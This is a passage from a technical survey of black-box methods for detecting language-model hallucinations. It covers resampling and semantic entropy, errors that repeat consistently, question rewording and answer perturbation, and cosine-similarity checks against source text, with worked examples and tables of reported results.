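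The figures in the first column look high partly because 73% of the sentences were inaccurate. On the second task, the best variant reached only 0.532. The samples were still more informative than GPT-3's own token probabilities, which is surprising for a method that needs only text. But they were less informative than real evidence. When the prompt variant was given the opening paragraph of the Wikipedia article instead of the samples, its correlation with the human scores rose from 0.78 to 0.86.

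### Measuring agreement between whole answers

When answers are short, a detector can compare them whole. Let *y* be the answer that the user sees and *y*₁ to *y_m* the further samples. Bouchard and Chauhan define these measures, among others:

- Exact match rate = (1/*m*) × the number of samples identical to *y*
- Non-contradiction probability = 1 − (1/*m*) Σ ½ [*c*(*y*, *y_j*) + *c*(*y_j*, *y*)]
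- Average cosine similarity = (1/*m*) Σ *v*(*y*) · *v*(*y_j*) / (‖*v*(*y*)‖ ‖*v*(*y_j*)‖)
- Discrete semantic entropy = −Σ *P*(*C*) ln *P*(*C*)

In the second formula, *c* is the probability of a contradiction according to an NLI model, averaged over both orders of the two texts. In the third, *v* is the embedding of an answer. Both formulas and the exact match rate measure confidence, so the hallucination score is one minus the value.

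Semantic entropy rises as the answers spread out, so it doesn't need to be reversed. The detector groups all *m* + 1 answers into clusters by meaning, putting two answers together if an NLI model finds that each entails the other. It then computes the entropy from *P*(*C*), the share of answers in each cluster *C*. Entropy is highest when every answer is in its own cluster, and dividing by that maximum, ln(*m* + 1), gives a score from 0 to 1.

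Suppose someone asks when a library opened and sees the answer "1962". Five more samples read "1962", "In 1962", "It opened in 1962", "1958" and "1971". Only one sample matches the answer exactly, so the exact match rate is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. By meaning, the six answers form clusters of 4, 1 and 1, and the semantic entropy is

−(4/6 ln 4/6 + 1/6 ln 1/6 + 1/6 ln 1/6) ≈ 0.87 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Dividing by ln 6 gives 0.48.

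Semantic entropy scores the whole set of answers and treats the one shown to the user like any other. If the user had seen "1958" and the samples had contained all four versions of 1962, the score would still be 0.48, although every sample would disagree with the answer shown. The other three measures compare each sample with that answer, so their scores would change.

### Six answers, eleven scores

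Semantic entropy depends only on the sizes of the clusters, and six answers can be grouped by size in only 11 ways.

| Cluster sizes | Score after division by ln 6 |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0 |
| 5, 1 | 0.25 |
| 4, 2 | 0.36 |
| 3, 3 | 0.39 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.48 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.56 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 0.61 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.69 |
| 2, 2, 1, 1 | 0.74 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.87 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |

Thresholds of 0.50 and 0.55 therefore flag the same answers. The lowest threshold that lets anything pass flags every question on which at least one of the six answers differs from the others. To get higher recall than that, an operator would have to flag everything.

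Sampling more answers increases the number of possible scores, and ten answers allow 40. But many of those scores are rare, because models often give the same answer every time.

### Wrong answers that repeat

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the semantic entropy is as low as possible, so the detector passes the answer. This is the main objection to resampling, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how much it matters.

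*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three open models on about 6,100 questions from FinQA, which require calculations from company filings. Wang drew eight fresh samples for every wrong answer and for 1,500 of the correct ones, then weighted the results to represent the full set. An answer counted as unanimous if all eight samples matched it. The first four columns show shares of all answers. The last two are calculated from those shares, for a system that flags every answer that was not unanimous.

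| Model | Unanimous, correct | Unanimous, wrong | Not unanimous, correct | Not unanimous, wrong | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64% | 19% | 6% | 11% | 37% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58% | 14% | 10% | 18% | 56% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30% | 5% | 30% | 35% | 88% | 50% |

Qwen was the most accurate of the three, but it also most often repeated the same wrong answer. All its unanimous answers have the same score, so no threshold can catch more than 37% of its errors without flagging every answer. Llama's answers varied so much that the detector would flag half of its correct ones. Consistent errors were less common on TAT-QA, an easier set of financial questions, where they made up 4% to 7% of answers. Wang also estimates that 4% to 6% of the automatic labels are wrong, so a few of the answers counted as consistent errors are probably correct.

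Larger models seem to repeat a higher proportion of their errors when asked again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted errors on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions, for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error consistent if all 15 new samples meant the same as the original answer. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. Resampling can therefore detect a smaller share of a larger model's errors.

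Tan and colleagues also measured how well semantic entropy separates each kind of error from correct answers. On four models, its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and 0.36 to 0.54 for consistent ones. The second range is low partly because the consistent errors were chosen for never varying, while the correct answers were not, so a correct answer that varied at all was likely to have higher entropy than the errors.

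*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) made a more even comparison by keeping only questions on which the model was highly consistent over five samples, whether right or wrong. On these questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.76. The AUROC was lower than on the full data in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, but it rose from 0.69 to 0.76 for Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions. The scores must still have varied somewhat after filtering, since identical scores for every answer would give an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

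These studies define consistency differently, so their counts are not comparable. For example, if a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, the chance that every sample repeats it falls from 59% with five samples to 43% with eight and 21% with 15.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used a looser agreement threshold and many more samples. The data came from 53 people on a graduate computing course, who drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases on the same questions, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those. GPT-4.1 was therefore more consistent than GPT-4.1 mini but slightly less accurate overall,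 at 48% against 52%.

A question with four options leaves less room for disagreement than an open question does. Agreement still correlated positively with correctness in all 12 combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, with rank correlations from 0.20 to 0.59. Asking GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step lowered the error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. Ding reports similar overconfidence in an exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

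*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) finds that in 16% to 47% of hallucinations from instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, the model had given substantial probability to the right answer. That share rose with model size, and the paper suggests this is because instruction tuning makes larger models commit more sharply to one answer. Resampling might still catch some of these errors, because an answer with substantial probability should appear in at least a few samples.

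It is harder to say whether newer models make more consistent errors, because Tan, Ding and Wang compared model sizes and families, but none of them followed one family through successive generations. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh and Shokri (2026) also vary the prompt when testing consistency, and they conclude more generally that detectors pick up consistency, not correctness.

### Correct answers that vary

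Resampling can also flag a good answer. If a user asks for a good novel about the sea, six samples may name six different novels, all real and suitable. Semantic entropy is then 1, the same as for six different invented dates. Bouchard and Chauhan note that exact matching suits tasks with a single correct answer but works poorly for tasks such as summarisation, where it also penalises small differences in phrasing.

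Long factual answers have a milder form of the problem. Suppose a biography gives its subject's birthplace correctly, but most of the samples leave it out. SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant has a model judge whether each sample supports the sentence, and samples that omit the birthplace don't support it. A true but rarely mentioned detail can therefore score almost as badly as an invented one.

Even on questions with one short answer, clustering can overstate how much the answers vary. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers to the question of which planet is third from the sun. Three answers amount to Earth, two to Saturn and one to Mars, but the NLI method produced five clusters instead of three. One difficulty was that "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn", but the reverse doesn't hold because the second sentence doesn't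 mention Earth. The two extra clusters raise the score from 0.56 to 0.87.

SINdex clusters the answers' embeddings instead of using the entailment test. It starts with each answer in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the closest clusters while their average cosine similarity is high enough. On the planet question, this produced the three expected clusters.

It also changes the entropy formula by multiplying each cluster's share *p* by the average cosine similarity within the cluster:

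SINdex = −Σ *p*′ ln *p*′, where *p*′ = *p* × average similarity

If ten answers form a single cluster with an average similarity of 0.97, the result is 0.03, whereas semantic entropy would be 0. Different sets of unanimous answers can therefore get slightly different scores, but the differences reflect how similarly the answers are worded and may have little to do with whether they are true. The adjustment can also lower the entropy, although Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that it can't. For ten answers in five pairs, each with a similarity of 0.96, it lowers the value from 1.61 to 1.58.

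### Samples, temperature and cutoffs

Each extra sample requires another generation, and the benefit shrinks quickly. With ChatGPT comparing the answers, SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant had a correlation of 0.76 with human passage scores using four samples and 0.78 using 20. For SINdex, gains levelled off after ten answers. More samples are more likely to include an occasional conflicting answer, but they don't help detect an error that the model repeats every time.

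Temperature affects how often the samples disagree. A temperature of *T* raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one a probability of 90% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, that becomes 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 99%, and the chance that 15 samples all repeat the error rises from 21% to 83%. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, so some of their consistent errors might have varied at the temperature of 1.0 that SelfCheckGPT and SINdex use. The drawback of a high temperature is that correct answers vary more too.

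The choice of comparison model also matters. In the SelfCheckGPT experiment, the NLI variant performed nearly as well as the prompt variant with much less computation. Weaker language models, including an earlier GPT-3 model and LLaMA, could not do the prompted comparison reliably. With four samples, replacing GPT-3 with ChatGPT as the comparison model raised the correlation from 0.73 to 0.76. Embeddings are faster than NLI. Abdaljalil and colleagues report a 60-fold speedup over NLI clustering, though they measured it with 200 answers per question, 20 times as many as they recommend.

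A detector that clusters embeddings needs a similarity cutoff to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. In tests with Llama-2-13B, SINdex's AUROC improved on all four datasets as the cutoff rose from 0.70 to 0.95. Raising it further on TriviaQA lowered the AUROC because answers with the same meaning but different wording began to fall into separate clusters.

The cutoff of 0.95 may not suit other detectors, because SINdex embeds the question together with each answer, so all the texts share some wording before they are compared. Abdaljalil and colleagues warn that a fixed cutoff may merge too many or too few answers in other settings. The labels are also a reason for caution, because an answer counted as correct only if its cosine similarity to the reference answer was above 0.95, measured with the same embedding model that SINdex uses for clustering. That could favour SINdex over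 semantic entropy, which it beat in all 16 combinations of model and dataset.

The threshold depends on all these choices. A single dissenting answer gives a score of 0.25 among six answers but only 0.13 among 11, even after normalisation. If an operator set the threshold at 0.2 and later doubled the extra samples from five to ten without adjusting it, the detector would stop flagging cases with one dissenting answer.

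## Rewording the question or altering the answer

Resampling repeats the question word for word, so it can't expose an error that depends on the wording. Perturbation changes the question or the answer in a way that should have a predictable effect on the truth. If the model's answer to a reworded question contradicts its answer to the original, at least one must be wrong.

In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked a model "Is 3691 a prime number?" It is prime, but the model said it was not, claiming that 7 and 13 divide it. Further samples gave the same answer, although one listed the divisors as 7 and 19. When asked whether the only factors of 3691 are itself and one, the same model correctly said yes.

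### Four rewordings of one question

SAC3 prompts a model to reword the original question in *k* ways, then uses another prompt to check that each new question has the same meaning and drops any that fail. The original model answers each remaining question one or more times. A language model then compares each new question and answer with the original pair, returning 0 if the pairs are equivalent and 1 if they are not. The score is the average of these values.

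The first three rewordings below come from the paper. The fourth is added here to show why the comparison must include the question.

| Reworded question | Answer | Equivalent to the original pair? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number 3691 prime? | Yes, it is prime | No | 1 |
| Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one? | Yes | No | 1 |
| Can 3691 only be divided by 1 and 3691? | Yes | No | 1 |
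| Is 3691 a composite number? | Yes, 7 divides it | Yes | 0 |

The instability is 3/4 = 0.75, because the last of the four new answers repeats the original error. A detector that compared only the words "yes" and "no" would have returned 1, because the original answer was "no" and all four new ones are "yes".

SAC3 also puts the original question and its rewordings to a second model. The combined score is

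score = *Q* + λ(*M* + *QM*)

where *Q* is the instability just calculated, *M* is the share of the second model's answers to the original question that conflict with the original answer, and *QM* is the same share for its answers to the rewordings. The weight λ is 1 by default. If the second model always answers that 3691 is prime, the score is 0.75 + 1 + 1 = 2.75 out of a possible 3. The second model can also be the one that is wrong, and then a correct answer gets a high score. There is still a good reason to include it: Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, found that checks on a single model's consistency already come close to the best that a trained classifier can do with the same answers, and that a second model adds information.

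SAC3's results are dated because they come from the time of ChatGPT's first models. Its AUROC was 0.994 on 500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers and 0.970 on 500 about US senators. On two sets of open questions, it was 0.880 and 0.772, which was 13.8 and 6.7 percentage points above a check that only resampled. The open questions are the better guide because every number in the prime set is prime and the wrong answers are synthetic copies of one sentence. The detector therefore only had to detect that the models usually called these numbers prime.

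### How much of the change is ordinary variation

An answer may change after a rewording simply because sampling is random. Suppose 4 of 10 rewordings change an answer, but so do 3 of 10 plain reruns. The plain reruns give the noise floor, and subtracting it leaves

0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1

so the wording accounts for only about one change in ten attempts. Even that is uncertain with so few answers. The standard error of the difference is √((0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 10), or about 0.21, and it would take about 180 rewordings and 180 reruns to bring it down to 0.05.

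*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) shows that outputs can often differ even when nothing is altered. GPT-4o-mini repeatedly continued its own text for 30 steps. Runs with new text inserted ended in a different cluster of meaning from their undisturbed counterparts up to 67% of the time, but two undisturbed runs also ended in different clusters about 35% of the time. Those figures describe drifting text, not answers to factual questions, so a detector needs its own measurement of this floor.

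Kaplanski recommends subtracting the floor, the rate at which answers change when the same question is rerun, before scoring hallucinations, but this can hide them. Subtracting the same average from every score leaves the ranking unchanged, while subtracting each question's own floor removes the disagreement that resampling uses as evidence. If an invented date changes in nine of ten reruns and nine of ten rewordings, the difference is zero and the answer looks safe. It is better to keep both numbers, because the rerun rate shows whether the answer is unstable and the difference shows whether rewording added anything.

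Another option is to lower the floor by having the model answer at temperature 0. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, but generated their six rewordings at temperature 1.0 to make them varied. This option isn't available when the provider fixes the temperature, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Astra.

### From the answer back to the question

A detector can also run the task in reverse. *InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) starts with a prompt that contains a few example questions with their answers, followed by the user's question. Once the model has answered, the detector puts each example's answer before its question, adds the new answer at the end, and prompts for the matching question. If the model has invented the cast of a film, the reconstructed question is likely to name a different film.

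The detector repeats this *K* times, embeds the reconstructed questions, and averages their cosine similarity to the original question. It flags the answer if the average is below a threshold. Yehuda and colleagues used *K* = 5 and raised the temperature with each attempt, according to

*T_i* = *T*₀ + *i*(1 − *T*₀)/*K*

where *T*₀ is the model's default temperature and *i* runs from 0 to *K* − 1.

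The questions covered the casts of 3,000 films, the authors and publication years of 3,000 books, and the capitals of 181 countries. The models were GPT-3 and two sizes of Llama 2, so these results are also dated. Llama-2-7B hallucinated on 87% of the films, where a cast list counted as wrong if its overlap with the true cast was below 80%. The table gives the AUROC for films and books. On the capitals, every method, including two simple cosine baselines, reached an AUROC of at least 0.93 for the Llama models, so that set barely distinguishes the methods.

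| Answers | Reconstruction by the same model | Reconstruction by all three models | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, films | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.782 |
| GPT-3, books | 0.709 | 0.710 | 0.685 |
| Llama-2-7B, films | 0.823 | 0.874 | 0.820 |
| Llama-2-7B, books | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.784 |
| Llama-2-13B, films | 0.801 | 0.842 | 0.794 |
| Llama-2-13B, books | 0.771 | 0.807 | 0.751 |

When the same model did both jobs, reconstruction had little advantage over SelfCheckGPT on the Llama answers, and it did worse on Llama-2-7B's answers about books. Most of the gain on the Llama answers came from adding the other models. The three-model version also made 15 reconstructions instead of five, which may account for part of that gain.

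The method needs an answer with enough information to identify its question. A list of actors nearly identifies a film, but "1962" or "No" could answer many questions, so a correct answer of that kind would often fail the test.

### Altering the claims and checking them against the source

When there is a source text, the detector can alter the answer instead of rewording the question. *MetaRAG* (Sok, Luz and Haddam, 2025) first has a model split the answer into claims. It then prompts a model to rewrite each claim *N* times with synonyms and *N* times with antonyms or negations. A verifier model reads each version beside the source text and replies "Yes" if the source supports it, "No" if the source contradicts it, or "Not sure".

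If the claim is sound, the source should support the synonyms and contradict the antonyms. Each reply that fits this pattern gets a penalty of 0, each opposite reply gets 1, and "Not sure" gets 0.5. A claim's score is its average penalty, and the answer's score is its highest claim score.

Take the library notice that gives a loan period of three weeks, and the claim that a loan lasts four weeks. With *N* = 2, the result might be:

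| Version of the claim | Verifier's reply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Synonym: members may keep books for four weeks | No | 1 |
| Synonym: the loan period is 28 days | No | 1 |
| Negation: a loan does not last four weeks | Yes | 1 |
| Antonym: a loan lasts only a few days | No | 0 |

The score is 0.75 rather than 1 because replacing a term with its antonym, unlike negating the whole claim, does not always reverse the claim's truth. A false claim can therefore remain false after the replacement.

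The same answer also claimed that members can renew online, which the notice doesn't mention. The verifier should reply "Not sure" to every version, so the score is exactly 0.5, which is the threshold Sok and colleagues use. They write in one place that the system flags scores above the threshold and in another that it flags scores at or above it. Only the second rule would catch plain unsupported additions like this one, which are among the errors the detector most needs to catch.

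Sok and colleagues tested the method on 67 answers about a company's internal documents, 31 of them hallucinated. They compared 26 configurations, using GPT-4.1 models and in some cases Claude Sonnet 4. The best one averaged an F1 of 0.94 over five runs, with a precision of 0.92 and a recall of 0.96. The configuration that came first in the initial comparison, also with 0.94, averaged only 0.91 when they ran it five more times. The 0.94 average is probably too high, because they had so few answers and chose the best configuration by its score on those same answers.

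The experiment also did not compare the method with any other detector. Every configuration used at least two versions of each kind, so it is unclear whether the verifier did better with the altered claims than it would have with the original ones.

### One more call, with doubt in the answer

*Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (Joo, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses only one extra answer. The model answers the question at temperature 0, then is asked again and completes an answer that begins "I am not sure but it could be". An NLI model compares the two answers, and the score is its raw output for contradiction minus its raw output for entailment.

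The 2025 paper used text-davinci-003, a much older GPT-3 model that continued whatever text it received. A chat model normally starts its own reply, so a user would have to tell it to open with those words, which could change the effect.

Joo and colleagues first checked by hand how often the answer changed, using about 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and NQ-open, a version of Natural Questions without the source articles. They tried two openings that express doubt and two that express certainty. The figures below are 100% minus the consistency rates they report. For a system that flags every changed answer, the "wrong" columns show recall and the "correct" columns the false alarm rate.

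| Opening | HotpotQA, wrong answers changed | HotpotQA, correct answers changed | NQ-open, wrong answers changed | NQ-open, correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I am not sure but it could be | 55% | 12% | 57% | 10% |
| I would need to double check but maybe it is | 54% | 14% | 52% | 12% |
| It must be | 67% | 17% | 59% | 11% |
| Undoubtedly it is | 57% | 10% | 54% | 10% |

Openings that expressed certainty worked about as well as those that expressed doubt, so the effect evidently doesn't depend on doubt. Part of the effect of "It must be" may come from completions such as "It must be impossible to answer this question without more information". All four openings expressed either doubt or certainty, so the experiment doesn't show whether a neutral opening would have worked too.

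The detector's AUROC, on the full sets of 5,949 and 3,610 questions, was:

| Method | HotpotQA | NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not sure but it could be" | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| "It must be" | 0.746 | 0.723 |
| Minimum of the two scores | 0.717 | 0.726 |
| SelfCheckGPT with NLI, eight samples | 0.730 | 0.681 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.665 | 0.638 |
| Token probabilities | 0.739 | 0.680 |

One extra answer roughly matched eight samples on HotpotQA and beat them on NQ-open. Joo and colleagues took the minimum of the two scores, hoping this would help with wrong answers that rarely change. The maximum would have suited that purpose better, because the minimum is high only if both openings change the answer, so it misses a wrong answer that only one of them changes.

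### Correct answers that change and wrong ones that don't

Every method that re-queries the model assumes that a correct answer survives the change and a wrong one doesn't. This assumption can fail in several ways.

Rewording a question may change its meaning. For example, "When did the library open?" could become "When did the library building open?", and if the library once moved, the two questions may have different correct answers. SAC3's equivalence check is meant to remove such cases, but it works by prompting a language model, which may miss the same ambiguity that the model writing the rewording missed.

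Correct answers may also be unstable. In experiments by Joo and colleagues, 10% to 17% of them changed when the opening changed, even though annotators counted partial agreement as no change.

Ingrained errors are the larger problem. When answers opened with "I am not sure but it could be", 43% to 45% of the wrong ones stayed the same. Joo and colleagues also tried to use the drop in the model's confidence to separate right from wrong among the unchanged answers, but the AUROC was mostly around 0.5.

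Ding and colleagues tried to catch such errors by comparing ChatGPT's answers in English and Chinese and by adding a second model, Qwen-Max. After they tuned the settings, detection accuracy was 73.0% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, but only 59.0% on TruthfulQA. ChatGPT alone answered about 48% of the TruthfulQA questions truthfully, so flagging every answer would have been right about 52% of the time. The popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests may well appear in both languages and both models.

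Greater sensitivity can also indicate a truthful answer. In *Shaking to Reveal*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe a white-box detector that appends a sentence to the answer, changing the tone but not the meaning, and measures how far the model's hidden states move. They argue that these states move further for a true answer because it rests on well-organised knowledge that noise can disrupt, while an invented one has little to disrupt. However, they train the detector on labelled answers to make the movement large for truthful answers and small for hallucinated ones, so the direction is partly built in. The result is also compatible with the text-based results, because hidden states can shift considerably without changing the words of the answer. "More sensitive" is therefore ambiguous unless the measurement is specified.

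### Removing the phrase that misleads

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, examine which part of a question drives the answer. In their example, a model must choose whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart is the musician who recorded for Warner Bros. Records but was not associated with the act All-Stars. It picks Clapton, although he was associated with the All-Stars. They attribute the error to the record label, which fits both men but may be more strongly tied to Clapton in the training data.

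Their detector blanks out each short span of the question in turn and measures how the model's preference shifts between its answer and an alternative. It then deletes the most influential span and repeats the measurement. A classifier trained on labelled answers turns the results into a score. This is a white-box method because it needs token likelihoods, input embeddings and hidden states. The AUROCs below, for answers from Llama-3.1-8B, therefore don't show what someone with access only to text could achieve.

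| Dataset | Span removal | SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ScientistQA, facts the model knows | 0.910 | 0.593 |
| TriviaQA | 0.949 | 0.747 |
| DROP, questions about a passage | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 0.747 | 0.790 |

Span removal did very well on factual questions but fell behind resampling on arithmetic. Tong and colleagues suggest that an arithmetic error is often spread over many steps, so removing one phrase doesn't repair it. Their own error analysis fits this explanation poorly. By their labels, a distracting phrase accounted for only 11% of the errors on TriviaQA, where the method was strongest, and 47% on GSM8K, where it was weakest. They caution that the labels are not strictly comparable across datasets.

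Other features of the experiment may partly explain the TriviaQA result. The model chose between the right answer and a prepared wrong one, which is easier to analyse than a free answer. When the detector no longer had the alternative, its AUROC dropped to 0.896. A classifier that used only hidden states, with no perturbation, reached 0.873.

Sensitivity alone did not separate right answers from wrong ones. On ScientistQA, blanking out a key phrase shifted the model's preference by 0.50 on average for correct answers and by 0.45 for wrong ones. The direction of the shift mattered, and a detector that only counts changes does not measure it. On 91 questions that the model had originally got wrong, it gave the right answer in 38% of new samples. Neutralising the phrase that favoured the wrong answer raised this to 52%, and neutralising the one that favoured the right answer lowered it to 15%.

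### Choosing the perturbation and the threshold

The type of perturbation should suit the material. Altering claims requires a source text, and reconstructing the question works only if the answer identifies it. Rewording is the most general method, but a light paraphrase may keep the phrase that caused the error, and a heavy one may change the question. Deleting words is even riskier. Without the clause about the All-Stars, for example, nothing in the question rules out Clapton.

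To find which version works best, the operator can apply each one to a small set of answers already known to be right or wrong and compare how often the right and wrong answers change. By that measure, "It must be" was the best opening on both of Joo and colleagues' datasets, with gaps of about 50 and 48 percentage points. On NQ-open, though, "I am not sure but it could be" had the higher AUROC, which uses the NLI model's graded score instead of a yes-or-no result for whether the answer changed. The comparison should therefore use the same kind of score as the finished detector.

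With one answer to each of *k* rewordings, only *k* + 1 scores are possible, so four rewordings give steps of 0.25. If the equivalence check rejects two of the four, a single changed answer scores 0.5 instead of 0.25, and the same threshold may now flag it. The detector should therefore replace rejected rewordings until it has the planned number. Someone should also read a sample of the rewordings that pass, because the share whose meaning has changed limits how low the threshold can be set.

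Suppose one rewording in ten passes the check with a changed meaning, and this always changes the answer. A system that flags an answer when any of four rewordings changes it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, of the correct answers that are otherwise stable. Requiring two changes lowers the figure to 5%, but the system then misses every wrong answer that only one of the four rewordings changes.

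## Comparing an answer with its source by cosine similarity

A cosine threshold only compares the embeddings of the answer and its source, so unlike judging, resampling and rewording, it needs no further output from a language model. The check is quick and easy to program. But an answer can closely resemble a source that doesn't support it, and this causes most of the method's failures.

### From two vectors to a flag

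The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of two vectors' matching coordinates, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose an answer has the vector (3, 4) and a source passage has (4, 3). The sum is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, both lengths are 5, and the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling the answer's vector to (6, 8) leaves the similarity at 0.96, because it depends only on the vectors' directions. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of coordinates.

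A source text usually has several passages, *p*₁ to *p_k*, and a good answer may rest on only one of them. The detector therefore takes the best match:

score = 1 − max cos(*v*(*y*), *v*(*p_j*))

Here *v*(*y*) is the embedding of the answer, and the maximum is taken over the passages. If a second passage has the vector (5, 0), its similarity to the answer is 15/25 = 0.6. The best match is still 0.96, so the score is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04 and the answer passes at a threshold of 0.2. Many papers state the cutoff as a similarity instead. A similarity cutoff of 0.8 is equivalent to a threshold of 0.2 on this score.

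### Sentence by sentence through a car manual

When a long answer is reduced to one vector, an invented sentence among several sound ones can go unnoticed. In *DELUCIONQA*, Sadat, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared sentences instead. They had ChatGPT answer questions about the 2023 Jeep Gladiator from retrieved passages of the car's manual, and crowd workers labelled each sentence of the answers. An answer counted as hallucinated if at least one of its sentences was unsupported by the passages, as in 738 of the 2,038 answers. In one of these, ChatGPT gave the key fob's range as up to several hundred feet, while an answer based on better passages gave 66 feet.

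The detector works in four steps:

1. Embed every sentence of the answer and every sentence of the retrieved text.
2. For each answer sentence, find the highest cosine similarity to any source sentence.
3. Mark the answer sentence as unsupported if that similarity is 0.6 or lower.
4. Flag the whole answer if it has at least one unsupported sentence.

Put as a score, this takes the worst sentence in the answer and flags at a threshold of 0.4. Sadat and colleagues chose the cutoff of 0.6 on a separate set of labelled answers, using a small embedding model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2. They compared it with a check that uses no embeddings and simply measures how much of the shorter sentence consists of longer runs of shared words. A third version accepted a sentence if either measure did. These are the F1 scores on the 671 test answers:

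| Method | F1, hallucinated answers | F1, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 63.8% | 73.6% |
| Word overlap | 63.9% | 78.3% |
| Either measure | 63.3% | 78.3% |

Word overlap found hallucinations as well as cosine similarity did and was better on correct answers. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 54.6% on the hallucinated ones, so neither method added much. The models behind these results are old, but Sadat and colleagues' explanation for the weak cosine result still applies. An answer sentence may merge facts from two source sentences and so closely resemble neither. If the two source sentences had the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), a sentence that combined them might have (1, 1), with a similarity of only 0.71 to each. A cutoff of 0.8 would flag it even though the source fully supports it. Sentences from the same document share a topic, so the real drop is usually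 smaller.

Word overlap can give low scores to faithful answers that paraphrase the source, as *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) shows for questions about company finances. The median share of an answer's word sequences that also appeared in the source was 0.545 for faithful answers and 0.338 for hallucinated ones. But the faithful answers ranged from near-quotations to loose paraphrases, and a quarter of them scored below 0.150, while a quarter of the hallucinated answers scored below 0.241. Embeddings should handle loose paraphrase better because they respond to meaning as well as wording, but the kind of meaning they capture is not well suited to checking facts.

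### Why Sydney looks as good as Canberra

Developers usually train sentence-embedding models contrastively, moving the vectors of related texts together and those of unrelated texts apart. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, argues that this brings texts together when they share vocabulary, topic and sentence form, whether or not they are true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" should therefore have nearly the same vector as answers to a question about the capital of Australia. Marín presents this as a working hypothesis and has no proof that it holds for every contrastively trained model.

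Published similarity values for negated sentences fit the hypothesis. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase that people had rated 0.96 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Embedding model | Similarity to the paraphrase | Similarity to the negation |
|---|---|---|
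| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| e5-base-v2 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

No cutoff for any of these models, or for the other four that Cao tried, can accept the paraphrase and reject the negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a similar case with SONAR embeddings and a longer sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98.

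Cao also negated sentences throughout the training set of the STS Benchmark, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated for similarity. Among pairs rated between 0.8 and 1, the models scored the first sentence as closer to its partner than to its own negation 77% of the time. In the remaining 23%, adding a "not" lowered the similarity no more than rewording the sentence with almost the same meaning.

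However, these comparisons mix the effects of meaning and word overlap, because a negated sentence keeps nearly all its words while a paraphrase replaces many of them. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) measured this overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both. It averaged about 0.715 for reversals made by small edits and 0.062 for faithful restatements. Embedding models may therefore be more sensitive to negation than these tests suggest, because shared words also raise the similarity scores. Separating the effects would require testing reversals in very different words and restatements in nearly the same ones. The distinction matters more to people who build embedding models than to someone running a detector, because the detector has to catch answers that copy a source sentence but get one word wrong.

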